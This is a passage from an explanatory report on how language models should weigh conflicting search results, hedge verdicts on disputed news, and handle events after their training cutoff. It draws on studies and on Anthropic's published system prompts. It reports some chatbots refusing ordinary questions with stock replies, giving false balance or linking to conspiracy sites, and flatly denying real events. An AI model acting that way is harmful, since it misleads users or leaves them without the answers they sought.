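The right response depends on why the sources disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements among Google results into types and gives an appropriate response for each. If some pages are out of date, the model should use the latest information. If experts disagree, it should describe their positions neutrally. If a page is wrong, the model should disregard that page. If the answers only seem to conflict because they concern different things, it should combine them. This last type matters for "lab leak", where one page may reject the claim that the virus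 was engineered while another leaves open the possibility of a lab accident.

Models often respond to conflicting sources in the wrong way. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a suitably balanced answer only 36% of the time when sources gave opposing views, but it answered suitably 74% of the time when some pages were outdated or wrong. The researchers found that when it failed on outdated pages, it often hedged or listed several possible answers, which is unnecessary if the newest page settles the matter. Telling models the correct type of disagreement raised the share of suitable answers by 24 percentage points on average across the models tested.

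A model has to identify the type of conflict itself. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the classification with newer models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70% right. They also found a smaller benefit from knowing the correct type, about 6 or 7 points depending on which model graded the answers. A disputed news story may be harder to classify than these questions, because the scheme allows only one type for each question, and one page of results can contain an outdated verdict, a real disagreement between experts and a false report.

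### Why the newest page is not always the best

Preferring recent pages seems an obvious protection against outdated ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them. It scored each document as follows:

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording

Relevance measures how closely the text's meaning matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. Replacement wording is 1 if the text explicitly mentions that one piece of guidance replaces another, and 0 otherwise.

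With correct dates, the re-ranker cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions. The improvement was small, since outdated documents still overturned 53% to 61% of right answers. Without dates, the differences were small and not statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document. It also scores recency in whole years, so it would give the March article about the mayor and the September report of the plea the same score.

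Web pages often lack reliable dates. Allein, Saelens and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Temporal Reasoning for Evidence-Based Fact-Checking*, improved automated fact-checking by adding dates, but could extract a publication date for only two thirds of 319,721 web documents. Dates can also mislead. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, point out that a publisher can reset a page's "last updated" date by fixing a typo.

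Fang and colleagues showed that a passage's publication date can influence how a model ranks it. They asked seven models to rank 100 passages by relevance, then added invented dates unrelated to the content and asked again. The passage in last place was dated 2025, and each higher one was dated a year earlier, back to 1926 for the top passage. All seven models moved "newer" passages up. The average date of the top ten moved forward by up to 4.78 years for the most susceptible model, Llama 3 8B, and by about one year for the least susceptible. These shifts are small on a hundred-year scale, but one passage moved 95 places. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

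Khatri and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing all dates did not significantly change how well models identified the type of disagreement. The models seemed to recognize outdated pages from their content, including phrases such as "former" or "as of". Together with Ahmed and colleagues' results, this suggests that models slightly favor pages with recent dates but seldom use the dates to work out whether a statement still holds.

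The newest page can be wrong even when its date is correct. It may be mistaken, like the page that described the Maduro capture as fabricated, or planted propaganda, like the stories in NPR's test. On the origin of COVID-19, a rule of trusting the newest source would have favored the American intelligence release of June 2026. Its heading attributed the virus to research in Wuhan, but the agencies had not jointly reached that conclusion.

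Models do not reliably spot false pages. Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions on which the search results agreed and rewrote one result to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported misinformation in 52% of the altered sets and in 3% of the originals. This should have been a fairly easy test, because the remaining pages mostly gave the correct answer. In the first hours of a news story, most of the pages may be false. Cattan and colleagues found misinformation in the results for only five of their 458 questions, but the questions were mostly general ones that search engines handle well.

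### A procedure for reading conflicting sources

A model, or a person checking one, can use the following steps when search results disagree. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure on a language model. Reading full pages also takes more work than reading excerpts.

1. Date each source. Note when the page appeared, when someone last changed it and how far its evidence runs.
2. Trace copies to their origin, and count all pages that rest on one report as one source.
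3. Look for corrections on the page itself and on the site of the original publisher.
4. Prefer the source nearest the evidence, such as a court record over an article about it.
5. Separate what someone has reported from what someone has confirmed.

The second step can change a conclusion considerably. Suppose a news report that the mayor took money is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, four independent reports would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If three of them copy the first, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%, so a model that counted each page as independent evidence would be far too confident.

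Suppose a user asks whether scientists made the COVID-19 virus, and the search returns Funke's withdrawn fact-check for PolitiFact, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *PolitiFact Quietly Retracts ‘Pants On Fire’ Lab Leak Fact Check*, and an article by Kerr (2021) on the site BizPac Review.

The fact-check appeared on September 16, 2020, and the editor's note above it is dated May 17, 2021. The main evidence dates from March to May 2020. It consists of the genome paper and statements Funke quotes from a WHO spokeswoman and from Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious-disease institute. A model that recorded only one date for the page would misjudge either the verdict or its withdrawal.

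The articles by Kerr and the Daily Caller News Foundation are the same text, republished with credit to the foundation, and describe PolitiFact's note. The three pages therefore provide one piece of news, that PolitiFact withdrew its verdict, and the two copies add no evidence about the virus. In the fact-check, Funke cites the genome paper, Fauci and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but these sources aren't fully independent either, because all three argued from the virus's genetics or evolution.

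A model may never receive an article's editor's note, because many search systems pass on only part of each page. Cattan and colleagues, for example, gave their models the 512-token passage that best matched the question, along with the title and a short snippet. For a question about the PolitiFact article, that passage could easily be the closing section with the "Pants on Fire" rating, far below the note. A developer could prevent this by always including any editor's note with the excerpt. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that a plain statement such as "PolitiFact withdrew this verdict on May 17, 2021" would help a large model more than the page's date.

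The genome paper is closer to the evidence than Funke's article, which is closer than the reports on its withdrawal. Even if a model can't read the paper, the quotations are worth checking, because the wording became firmer as it was passed along. Fauci said the evidence was "very, very strongly leaning" against deliberate manipulation, but Funke's summary was that the genome "rules out" manipulation. The closest source can still be partial, so a model should also look for a later assessment by people who did not write the original.

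PolitiFact's own page confirms that it withdrew its verdict on Li-Meng Yan's claim that scientists made the virus, but nothing on the three pages confirms the claim itself. A model that reads "retracted" as "true after all" has therefore misread the page. PolitiFact introduced its revised assessment with the word "currently", which refers to May 2021, so the model needs one more search to find out where the claim stands now. That search should turn up the 2025 report by WHO's expert group.

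## Choosing between a firm verdict, a hedge and no answer

After a model has searched, or found that it can't, it still has to decide how firmly to word its answer. The wording matters most when the model hasn't searched, because nothing else will warn the user that a remembered verdict may be out of date.

### Five kinds of answer

Suppose someone asks in December whether the mayor took the contractor's money, and the model can't search and knows nothing after April. It could give:

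- a firm verdict, such as "The allegation is unproven"
- a dated verdict, such as "As of April, nobody had confirmed the allegation"
- a stated probability, such as "There is about a 40% chance that the allegation is true"
- an account of who says what, such as "A newspaper reported the payments, and the mayor denies them"
- no answer, such as "I can't discuss this case"

A firm verdict is the shortest response and, if it is right, the most useful. For a claim that nobody is likely to reopen, anything weaker is misleading. The drawback is that readers can't tell from a firm verdict whether the evidence has changed since the model was trained.

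A verdict that includes its date stays accurate when the story changes. "As of April, nobody had confirmed the allegation" is still true after the guilty plea in September, and a reader who notices the date knows to check what has happened since. But the model has to know when its information ends, and effective cutoffs can fall well before announced ones. A model that missed the coverage from February to April would be wrong to write "as of April". It is safer for a model to name the last event it remembers, for example "In March a newspaper reported the payments". Adding a date also doesn't correct a verdict that was too strong when it was made, such as "false" for the laboratory-accident claim in March 2020.

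A stated probability lets users decide how much risk to accept, and researchers can later check it against what happened. For disputed news, though, the number would usually be a guess. Qian and colleagues found large errors in models' reports of what they know, and nobody has measured how often disputed claims change status. A bare percentage is also unfair to a named person, since "a 13% chance that the mayor is corrupt" spreads suspicion without giving evidence the mayor could rebut. Probabilities suit forecasts better, because there is often a record of similar cases.

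Describing each side's position works well when qualified people disagree, as they do about the origin of COVID-19, but not when one side has been shown to be wrong. Even in a real dispute, the description is not much help unless it includes how many specialists hold each position and what evidence they have.

Declining to answer avoids stating a falsehood, which is why Meta chose it for questions about the Trump shooting. But the user learns nothing, and even a model with no information can instead say so and suggest where to look.

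### A threshold for calling a claim false

The choice between a firm "false" and a hedge depends on how likely the claim is to be true and how much harm each error does. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, D the cost of a wrong denial and H the cost of a needless hedge. Calling the claim false costs D if it is true and nothing otherwise, so the average cost is p × D. If a hedge costs H, the firm denial is the cheaper choice when

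p < H / D

If a wrong denial is ten times as bad as a needless hedge, the model should hedge when a claim's chance of being true is above 0.10. The accusation in the earlier staleness example had a 0.13 chance of being true, so the model should give a dated verdict. If the chance were 0.01, the model should simply call the claim false.

This rule penalizes hedging slightly too much, because it counts a hedge as needless even when the claim turns out to be true. Without a penalty for those hedges, the threshold becomes H / (H + D), which is 1/11 or about 0.09. Estimates of p are far too rough for that difference to matter.

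The relative costs matter much more:

| Cost of a wrong denial, in needless hedges | Threshold | Claim at 0.13 | Claim at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | False | False |
| 5 | 0.20 | False | False |
| 10 | 0.10 | Dated verdict | False |
| 50 | 0.02 | Dated verdict | False |
| 200 | 0.005 | Dated verdict | Dated verdict |

Hedging becomes better than denying a claim when the ratio of the harm from a wrong denial to the harm from a hedge (H) exceeds 1/p, where p is the probability that the claim is true. That threshold is 100 for the claim at 0.01 but only about 7.7 for the claim at 0.13. People who disagree a lot about the harms would still agree on the first claim, while a small disagreement could change the answer on the second. A hedge is the safer choice in close cases. For the 0.13 claim, hedging causes only 0.09 H more expected harm than denying if the true ratio is 7, but denying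 causes 0.3 H more than hedging if the ratio is 10.

H also depends on the form of the hedge. Readers can take in "as of April" in less than a second, while three sentences about evolving situations can make the answer hard to find. If H is half as large for a dated verdict as for an ordinary hedge, the threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the model should date more of its verdicts. If declining to answer is five times as bad as an ordinary hedge, it is better than a firm denial only above a threshold of 0.50, and even then a dated verdict would be better.

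A verdict that a model can state firmly at first may need a date later. In the staleness example, the chance that the accusation is true starts at 0.05 and passes 0.10 after about seven months. A model without search could therefore say "false" three months after its cutoff, but should add a date by month nine.

### The accused and their accusers

When a chatbot wrongly confirms an accusation, an innocent person can lose a job or a reputation. When it wrongly says an accusation has been debunked, the accuser looks like a liar, and other people with similar evidence may keep quiet. Both harms are reasons to be slow to give a firm verdict about a named person.

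Likewise, a model should call an accusation true only if the chance that it is false is below H divided by the harm of a wrong confirmation. If a wrong confirmation does fifty times as much harm as a needless hedge, the accusation has to be at least 98% likely to be true. In the earlier example of four news reports, three of which copied the first, the probability was 75%, so the model should attribute the accusation to the newspaper that made it. A guilty plea would normally meet the threshold. With these numbers, a model should neither confirm nor reject an accusation that is between 10% and 98% likely to be true, and most unresolved accusations probably fall in that range.

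Hedging can also hurt the accused. If an inquiry cleared the mayor in May and a chatbot still answers that the allegations "remain unproven", it prolongs the suspicion. If this makes a needless hedge three times as harmful as usual, while a wrong denial is as harmful as before, the threshold for calling the accusation false rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The claim at 0.13 would then get a firm denial, which would be unfair to the accuser if the inquiry was mistaken.

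A model can avoid most of this conflict by naming the event. "An inquiry cleared the mayor in May" gives the mayor the benefit of the finding and stays accurate even if someone later overturns it. The same approach protects accusers. If police closed a case for lack of evidence, the model should say that, because "debunked" suggests someone showed the accusation to be false. It should say an accuser withdrew a claim only if the accuser did, not because a newspaper stopped covering it.

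### How readers react to hedged wording

Hedges help only if readers respond to them sensibly. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. This seems to be because they relied less on the engine's wrong answers, although some people still followed them. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

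This suggests that "I have no information after April" might work better than "Information may be out of date". But a hedge that makes people less likely to accept an answer will presumably also make them less likely to accept a correct one, so hedging on everything would lose some of the benefit.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own internal confidence. People overestimated how accurate the standard answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match each model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

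That method would probably fail on stale verdicts. Elbadry and colleagues found that models are often just as confident in an outdated answer as in a current one, so matching the wording to internal confidence could make a stale verdict sound firmer. For disputed news, the hedge should depend on the chance that the status has changed. Models should also avoid long, careful-sounding paragraphs, which, given the finding about length, may make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

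Neither experiment used news claims, and no published study seems to have tested whether readers notice a date in a verdict or act on it. The position of the hedge probably matters too, since readers can miss a late caveat, such as the one Meta AI gave about the Ukrainian soldiers.

### The false-balance objection

Critics of hedging argue that it creates false balance by presenting debunked claims as serious rivals to well-established facts. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Queensland University of Technology in Australia, illustrates this. In late 2024, the researchers posed as someone "casually curious" about nine conspiracy theories and put scripted questions to seven chatbots.

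Five of the theories were old ones that the researchers regarded as thoroughly debunked:

- aircraft trails contain harmful chemicals
- someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald killed President John F. Kennedy
- the US government was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001, or let them happen
- Barack Obama was born in Kenya
- there is a plot to replace white populations

The other four claims were spreading at the time: that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that the assassination attempt on Donald Trump was staged, and that Trump's side rigged the 2024 election.

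The chatbots usually described a theory and then countered it with facts. Leading questions made little difference. They countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones, and were non-committal in 14% and 18%, respectively.

The differences between products were larger. Perplexity countered the theories most consistently. Gemini 1.5 Flash often declined to answer, giving stock replies to 36 of roughly 90 questions, mostly on political subjects. Grok-2 Mini gave the most false balance, especially in its joking "Fun Mode". When asked whether Trump had rigged the election, it replied that "the truth, much like dark matter, remains elusive". When asked about September 11, it directed users to websites that promote the theory.

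The chatbots were also much less firm about the Kennedy assassination than about the other theories. In its first sentence, before naming Oswald, ChatGPT 4 Mini mentioned the idea that the CIA was involved, though it added that there was no concrete evidence. FitzGerald and colleagues treat such answers as problematic, but they also suggest that the pattern reflects "genuinely open questions" about the assassination. If those questions are open, some of the doubt was justified. A model can acknowledge gaps in the record without presenting the CIA and Oswald as equally likely culprits.

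These results are a poor guide to current products, because all the models date from 2024 or earlier and xAI removed the button for Fun Mode in December 2024. The researchers did not ask follow-up questions, and their coders agreed only moderately on which answers were non-committal. The study treated all nine theories as false, so it can't show how chatbots handle a change of status, and a chatbot that rejected every accusation of secret wrongdoing would have done very well.

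A model's doubt about a verdict should depend on how likely the verdict is to have changed, however heated the dispute is. People have argued about Obama's birthplace for more than fifteen years, but no pending trial or sealed record could plausibly overturn the answer. Suppose that a model remembers such a claim as having a 0.5% chance of being true, that there is a 1% chance its status has since changed, and that 60% of claims whose status changes turn out to be true. The chance that the claim is true is then 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.6, or about 0.011, so the model should plainly answer "false". A bribery case with a trial next month needs a dated verdict, even if hardly anyone is arguing about it.

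A theory's age is also a poor guide to how firmly to answer. The Hurricane Milton claim was days or weeks old when the researchers asked about it, but the chatbots countered it about as firmly as they did the September 11 theories. They were right to, since nobody can create or steer a hurricane. The chatbots were less firm about the claims that Trump had staged the shooting or rigged the election. FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that companies concentrate their safeguards on racism, national traumas and long-running political disputes, though they could only infer this from the answers. If so, the chatbots' firmness depended partly on how much a bad answer would embarrass the company.

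A weakness of the reply is that a model must estimate the chance of change from text, and believers in a debunked theory constantly announce new evidence. A model that counted those announcements would hedge most on the theories with the most vocal believers, as the critics fear. It should instead look for something specific that could change the verdict, such as an open investigation, and treat the claim as settled if it finds no such thing.

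This test would have worked fairly well in the 2020 dispute over a laboratory leak. It would have called for doubt about whether an accident had happened, because the relevant records were in China, and allowed a firmer answer on whether the virus was engineered. But PolitiFact later withdrew its verdict on engineering too, so the test would not have prevented every verdict that was later withdrawn.

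A hedge can also express doubt while showing which explanation has more support, as in "As of June 2025, WHO's experts favored an animal origin but had not ruled out a laboratory accident." False balance is mainly a risk in answers that report who says what without weighing the positions.

For claims that are plainly false, some evidence favors correcting them directly and giving reasons. The 2025 preprint of the QUT study, also by FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, describes research in which long conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in particular conspiracy theories by around 20%, and the effect lasted more than two months. The preprint also cites a finding that corrections work better when they are not part of a "truth scale", a graded rating like PolitiFact's. That is another reason not to attach a probability to a claim that has only a 0.01 probability of being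 true.

Refusing to answer may do harm. FitzGerald and colleagues warn that a person who gets no answer from Gemini may ask Grok instead, and that bluntly shutting down a question may be nearly as damaging as endorsing the theory the person asked about. The second warning is speculative, because the researchers did not measure what users came to believe. They cited a 2010 study in the preprint in which corrections appeared to strengthen false beliefs, but dropped it from the published article. A model can also be firm about a claim without scolding the person who asked.

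### The label "conspiracy theory"

According to FitzGerald and colleagues, the most common definition of a conspiracy theory is an attempt to explain an event by the hidden actions of powerful people. Such an explanation may be true or false. Early suspicions that President Richard Nixon's staff were covering up the Watergate burglary would have met the definition and were correct.

In practice, people use "conspiracy theory" as a verdict. The preprint explicitly reserves "conspiracy" for events that authoritative evidence has confirmed, such as Watergate, and "conspiracy theory" for claims that lack such evidence, so a claim stops being a conspiracy theory once someone proves it. The label doesn't show when the judgment was made, and a model can keep repeating it long after the evidence has changed. *The Washington Post* also treated the label as a verdict when it removed "conspiracy theory"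 from its story about Tom Cotton.

The term "conspiracy theory" never fit Cotton's claim very well, because a laboratory accident doesn't require a conspiracy, though concealing the accident would. Applying the term to the whole subject treats the accident, the alleged cover-up and the claim that the virus was engineered as if they were the same, but the evidence for each is different.

Calling a claim a conspiracy theory may not make people doubt it. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Wood (2016) asked 150 people to judge a list of historical and speculative theories. They rated the theories no less likely when they were labelled "conspiracy theories" than when they were labelled "ideas". In a second experiment, 802 people read a news article about invented corruption allegations, and calling the allegations a conspiracy theory did not make readers believe them less.

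A model should usually state the claim and the evidence without calling the claim a conspiracy theory, and it shouldn't reject a claim because of that label. "No, aircraft trails are mostly ice crystals" is more informative than "That is a conspiracy theory", and less insulting to someone who was only curious. The label is useful when the user asks about conspiracy theories as a subject, or when the model is reporting that someone else used it.

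### Four model answers

**An unfamiliar event after the cutoff.** Suppose a user asks on January 3, 2026, why the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, and the model's knowledge ends in September 2024. Without search, it could answer:

> My knowledge ends around September 2024, when Maduro was president, so I can't confirm or rule out a later event. A current news report should settle it.

Anthropic similarly instructs Claude not to confirm or deny later events that it can't check. The threshold supports this. In the earlier example of 100 startling events missing from a model's memory, 30 were real, and 0.30 is too high for a denial unless a wrong denial costs only about three times as much as a needless hedge. With search, the model could answer:

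> US forces attacked Caracas and captured Maduro on January 3, 2026.

The model should then give the reasons officials have offered, attributed to them. In the first hours, it should also say which news organizations have confirmed the capture and when, because early details often change.

**An allegation against a named person.** For the question about the mayor, a model whose knowledge ends in April could answer without search:

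> In March a newspaper reported that the mayor had taken money from a contractor. The mayor denied it, and I know of no confirmation up to April. A court or an investigation may have settled the matter since then, so it's worth checking recent news before relying on this.

After a search in December, the answer should be much shorter:

> Yes. The mayor pleaded guilty in September to taking money from the contractor.

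Adding "allegedly" here would be a needless hedge. If the search finds no charge, ruling or correction, the model should say the allegation is still unproven as of December and mention what it checked. It should also make sure the results concern the right person, since an official with a common name could easily be blamed for someone else's crime.

**A long-debunked claim.** If a user asks whether Barack Obama was born in Kenya, the answer should be the same with or without search:

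> No. Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii, in 1961, and his birth certificate is public.

A model with search can link to the certificate. The model shouldn't add "as of my last update", because that would suggest the answer might change. It also doesn't need to explain why some people believe the claim, unless the user asks.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest of the four cases, because two courts reached opposite results within a month. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude it from defense contracts. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

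The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first decision on August 27, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also found that the designation broke the law it was based on. MeriTalk reported that the ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

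On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation 2–1. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". The two rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently. According to 杨's Chinese news report, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, the law in the California case covers only adversaries who might deliberately sabotage or infiltrate government systems, while the other law doesn't require a bad motive.

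Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued that the court would probably agree to do so, which means it had not yet decided. A model with search could therefore answer in early December:

> The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California held one designation unconstitutional on August 27, 2026, and blocked it. An appeals court upheld the other on September 25, so that one still stands. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, and I found no decision on the request as of November 20.

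A model whose knowledge ends in June would remember an earlier stage. As Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court refused on April 8 to pause the designation before it, while a California judge was blocking the government's wider ban. Without search, the model could answer:

> As of June 2026, both of Anthropic's lawsuits were undecided. A California judge had temporarily blocked the government's wider ban on the company, but an appeals court in Washington had refused to pause a separate designation and heard arguments on May 19. Both courts may have ruled since, so it's worth checking the latest news.

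A model whose search returned only one ruling would give a confident answer that was only half true. If it found only MeriTalk's August report, it could say that a judge had struck down the designation. A model that preferred the newest page might find ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) and say that the courts had sided with the Pentagon. In both cases, the phrase "the designation" would be misleading because there are two designations.

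Some of the sources also contain mistakes. 杨 names Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson as the author of the majority opinion, while the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse names Judge Gregory Katsas and lists Henderson as the dissenter. The Clearinghouse describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a risk, which seems inconsistent with a dissent and is probably missing a "not". A short answer doesn't need the judges' names, and a model that includes them should check them against the opinion.

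If the user asks whether Anthropic's technology is dangerous, the rulings are not a direct answer. The appeals court decided that Hegseth had acted within the law. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded in the case there that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Claude also has a particular reason to name the courts and dates, because the dispute involves its own developer and users may reasonably suspect it of taking sides.

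## Developers' written instructions on events after the cutoff

A developer can ask for answers like these in the system prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the company uses this prompt to give Claude current information, such as the date, at the start of every conversation in its web and mobile apps, and to encourage certain behaviors.

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change how a released model treats recent events. Retraining takes computing power and new testing, whereas an edited sentence can apply to the next conversation. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls such edits "hot fixes". His example is a line telling Claude to avoid the word "honestly". He suspects Anthropic either found this habit hard to train out or noticed it too late. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system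 prompt*, suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do. If that's right, an instruction not to deny recent events probably means that earlier models denied them.

Instructions don't always work. Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 a line from an older Claude prompt about checking whether a familiar puzzle had changed, and the model still got an altered riddle wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a small model could repeat the year in its system prompt while using verb tenses that fitted another year. But Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its app's prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than with no system prompt. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for instructions about recent news.

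### The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic published its system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. About 200 words near the end concern the knowledge cutoff.

The instructions begin with the cutoff date. Claude's reliable knowledge runs to the end of June 2026, and after that it "can't answer reliably". Willison noticed that Anthropic's 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 gave a cutoff of January 2025 although the training data ran to March, and he guessed that the earlier date kept the model from answering confidently from incomplete reports. Fable 5.1 has no such gap, because its reliable knowledge and its training data both end in June 2026. Like Haiku 5.5, which has the same dates, it may know less about the spring of 2026 than its prompt implies.

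Anthropic instructs Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual" from June 2026 would when talking to someone from today, and the software inserts today's date into the instruction. This is a good way to describe the situation. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" about the Maduro raid, but a sensible person wouldn't say that to a visitor from six months in the future.

Under the prompt's next instructions, if a user mentions an event that may have happened after the cutoff, Claude should say it often can't know either way, and neither confirm nor deny any later claim that it can't verify without a search. If the user asks about something current, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note it may be outdated and point to web search.

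These rules don't clearly cover some disputed claims. If a user asks whether the mayor took the contractor's money, the alleged event predates the cutoff, so the rule on later claims doesn't clearly apply. The final sentence fits best, since Anthropic asks Claude there to send the user to web search wherever its knowledge "could be superseded". That works well for a pending trial, but taken literally it would cover almost any fact, and Anthropic also tells Claude to mention the cutoff only when relevant. Claude therefore has to judge which verdicts are likely to have changed. It will probably do worst on claims that were reopened after training, because it remembers them as settled.

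Anthropic doesn't publish much of what it tells Claude about searching. When Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt, the response described separate blocks for web search, memory and other features. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but leaked copies also contain search instructions. In the 2025 copy that Willison examined, Claude was instructed to search immediately on time-sensitive topics. If it was unclear whether a question needed a search, Claude was to answer directly and offer one. In that case, a user asking about a reopened claim would get the outdated verdict before the offer to search.

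The guidance on searching has since become looser. Breunig compared leaked copies of the instructions for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that Anthropic had removed a scale that suggested one tool call, such as a search, for a single fact and three to five for a medium task. Claude should now use as many as it needs "to answer well, and no more". This is probably an improvement for disputed news, because "Did the mayor take the money?" looks like a question about a single fact, and one search might return only the March article.

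### What changed after 2024

The prompt that Anthropic wrote for Claude 3 Opus in July 2024 appears, in English, in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026). Most of the rules above are missing from it:

| Subject | Claude 3 Opus, July 2024 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | August 2023 | End of June 2026 |
| Later events | Answer as an informed person from August 2023 would | The same approach, but neither confirm nor deny what it can't verify |
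| Facts that may have changed | No separate instruction | Give the latest information and say it may be outdated |
| Web search | Not mentioned; Claude can't open links | Suggest it |
| Controversial topics | Give objective information without implying that both sides are reasonable | Give a fair, accurate overview of existing positions |

In its 2024 prompt, Anthropic instructed Claude to answer as an informed person from August 2023 would. The main gap was that such a person might well deny a surprising report, and Anthropic hadn't told Claude not to. By May 2025, it had added that Claude "neither agrees with nor denies" claims about events after the cutoff. That version also said Claude "can't know" about these events, which Anthropic has since changed to "often can't know". The newer wording is more accurate for a model that has learned a little about the months after its reliable cutoff.

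The last row of the table also matters for disputed claims. The 2024 rule would have discouraged false balance on Obama's birthplace, but it works badly for an open question, such as one about a laboratory accident, where there are reasonable people on both sides. Anthropic's newer approach of giving an overview of positions can make a settled question look open. Under a line in the October 30, 2026, prompt for Claude Opus 5, Claude should state "settled facts and broad consensus plainly" and add no verdict of its own on what people genuinely contest. This is still difficult to apply when a claim moves from one group to the other after the cutoff.

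Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, as the company lists Fable 5.2 in its prompts dated November 9, 2026. It updated the prompts for the older Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 on the same day. Their cutoff rules match Fable 5.1's, except that the dates differ and the Fable 5.1 prompt has a few extra sentences on unverified facts and names.

### The export-control notice

Anthropic also sometimes uses the system prompt to supply a fact from after the model's cutoff. The reliable cutoff for Claude Opus 5 is the end of May 2026. On June 12, Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Under the general rule, Opus 5 could not confirm or deny these events without search.

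Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page with the prompts in English, contains a notice of about 140 words on the suspension. The notice includes the dates, a link to Anthropic's statement, and an explanation that Claude knows of these events only from the notice. If a user asks about the events, Claude should confirm that they happened. Because "things may have developed since this notice", Claude should search for newer information if it can, and otherwise suggest that the user check Anthropic's site. Willison quoted the notice on August 9 and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the controls. Anthropic had already included it in the first Opus 5 prompt, on July 24.

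This notice is close to an ideal dated verdict, but it omits the date Anthropic wrote it. Anthropic repeated it word for word on October 30 and November 9. A model given the notice in November could tell that the last event was on July 1, but not whether anyone had checked the story since.

Another passage in the same prompt shows how notices can become outdated. As a safety measure, Anthropic sends some questions meant for Fable to Opus 5 instead. In July, it warned Claude that users might be confused because the arrangement was "very recent!" The same words were still in the November 9 prompt, more than three months later.

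A notice can also help with events before the cutoff. In several 2026 prompts, Anthropic tells Claude not to recommend the helpline of NEDA, an American eating disorders charity, because it has been permanently disconnected. NEDA closed the helpline in 2023, so these models' training data should cover the closure. Anthropic presumably keeps the instruction because so many older pages still recommend the number. A similar notice could work for a fact-check that its publisher has withdrawn.

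The prompt for Claude Opus 4 included a notice that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and was president. Willison suggests the notice was necessary because models had learned so well to reject Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. If so, a correct verdict on one claim interfered with a similar claim that was true. According to Willison, Anthropic removed a notice about Trump's presidency in April 2026, when the stated cutoff moved to January 2026 with Opus 4.7.

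Notices can cover only a few events, so search is a much better tool for most stories. At 140 words each, notices on a thousand disputed stories would add 140,000 words to a prompt that the model processes in every conversation, and someone would have to keep them all up to date. A long notice can also distract the model. Willison observes that models tend to bring up whatever is in their system prompt, and in the election notice, Anthropic told Claude not to mention the information unless it was relevant.

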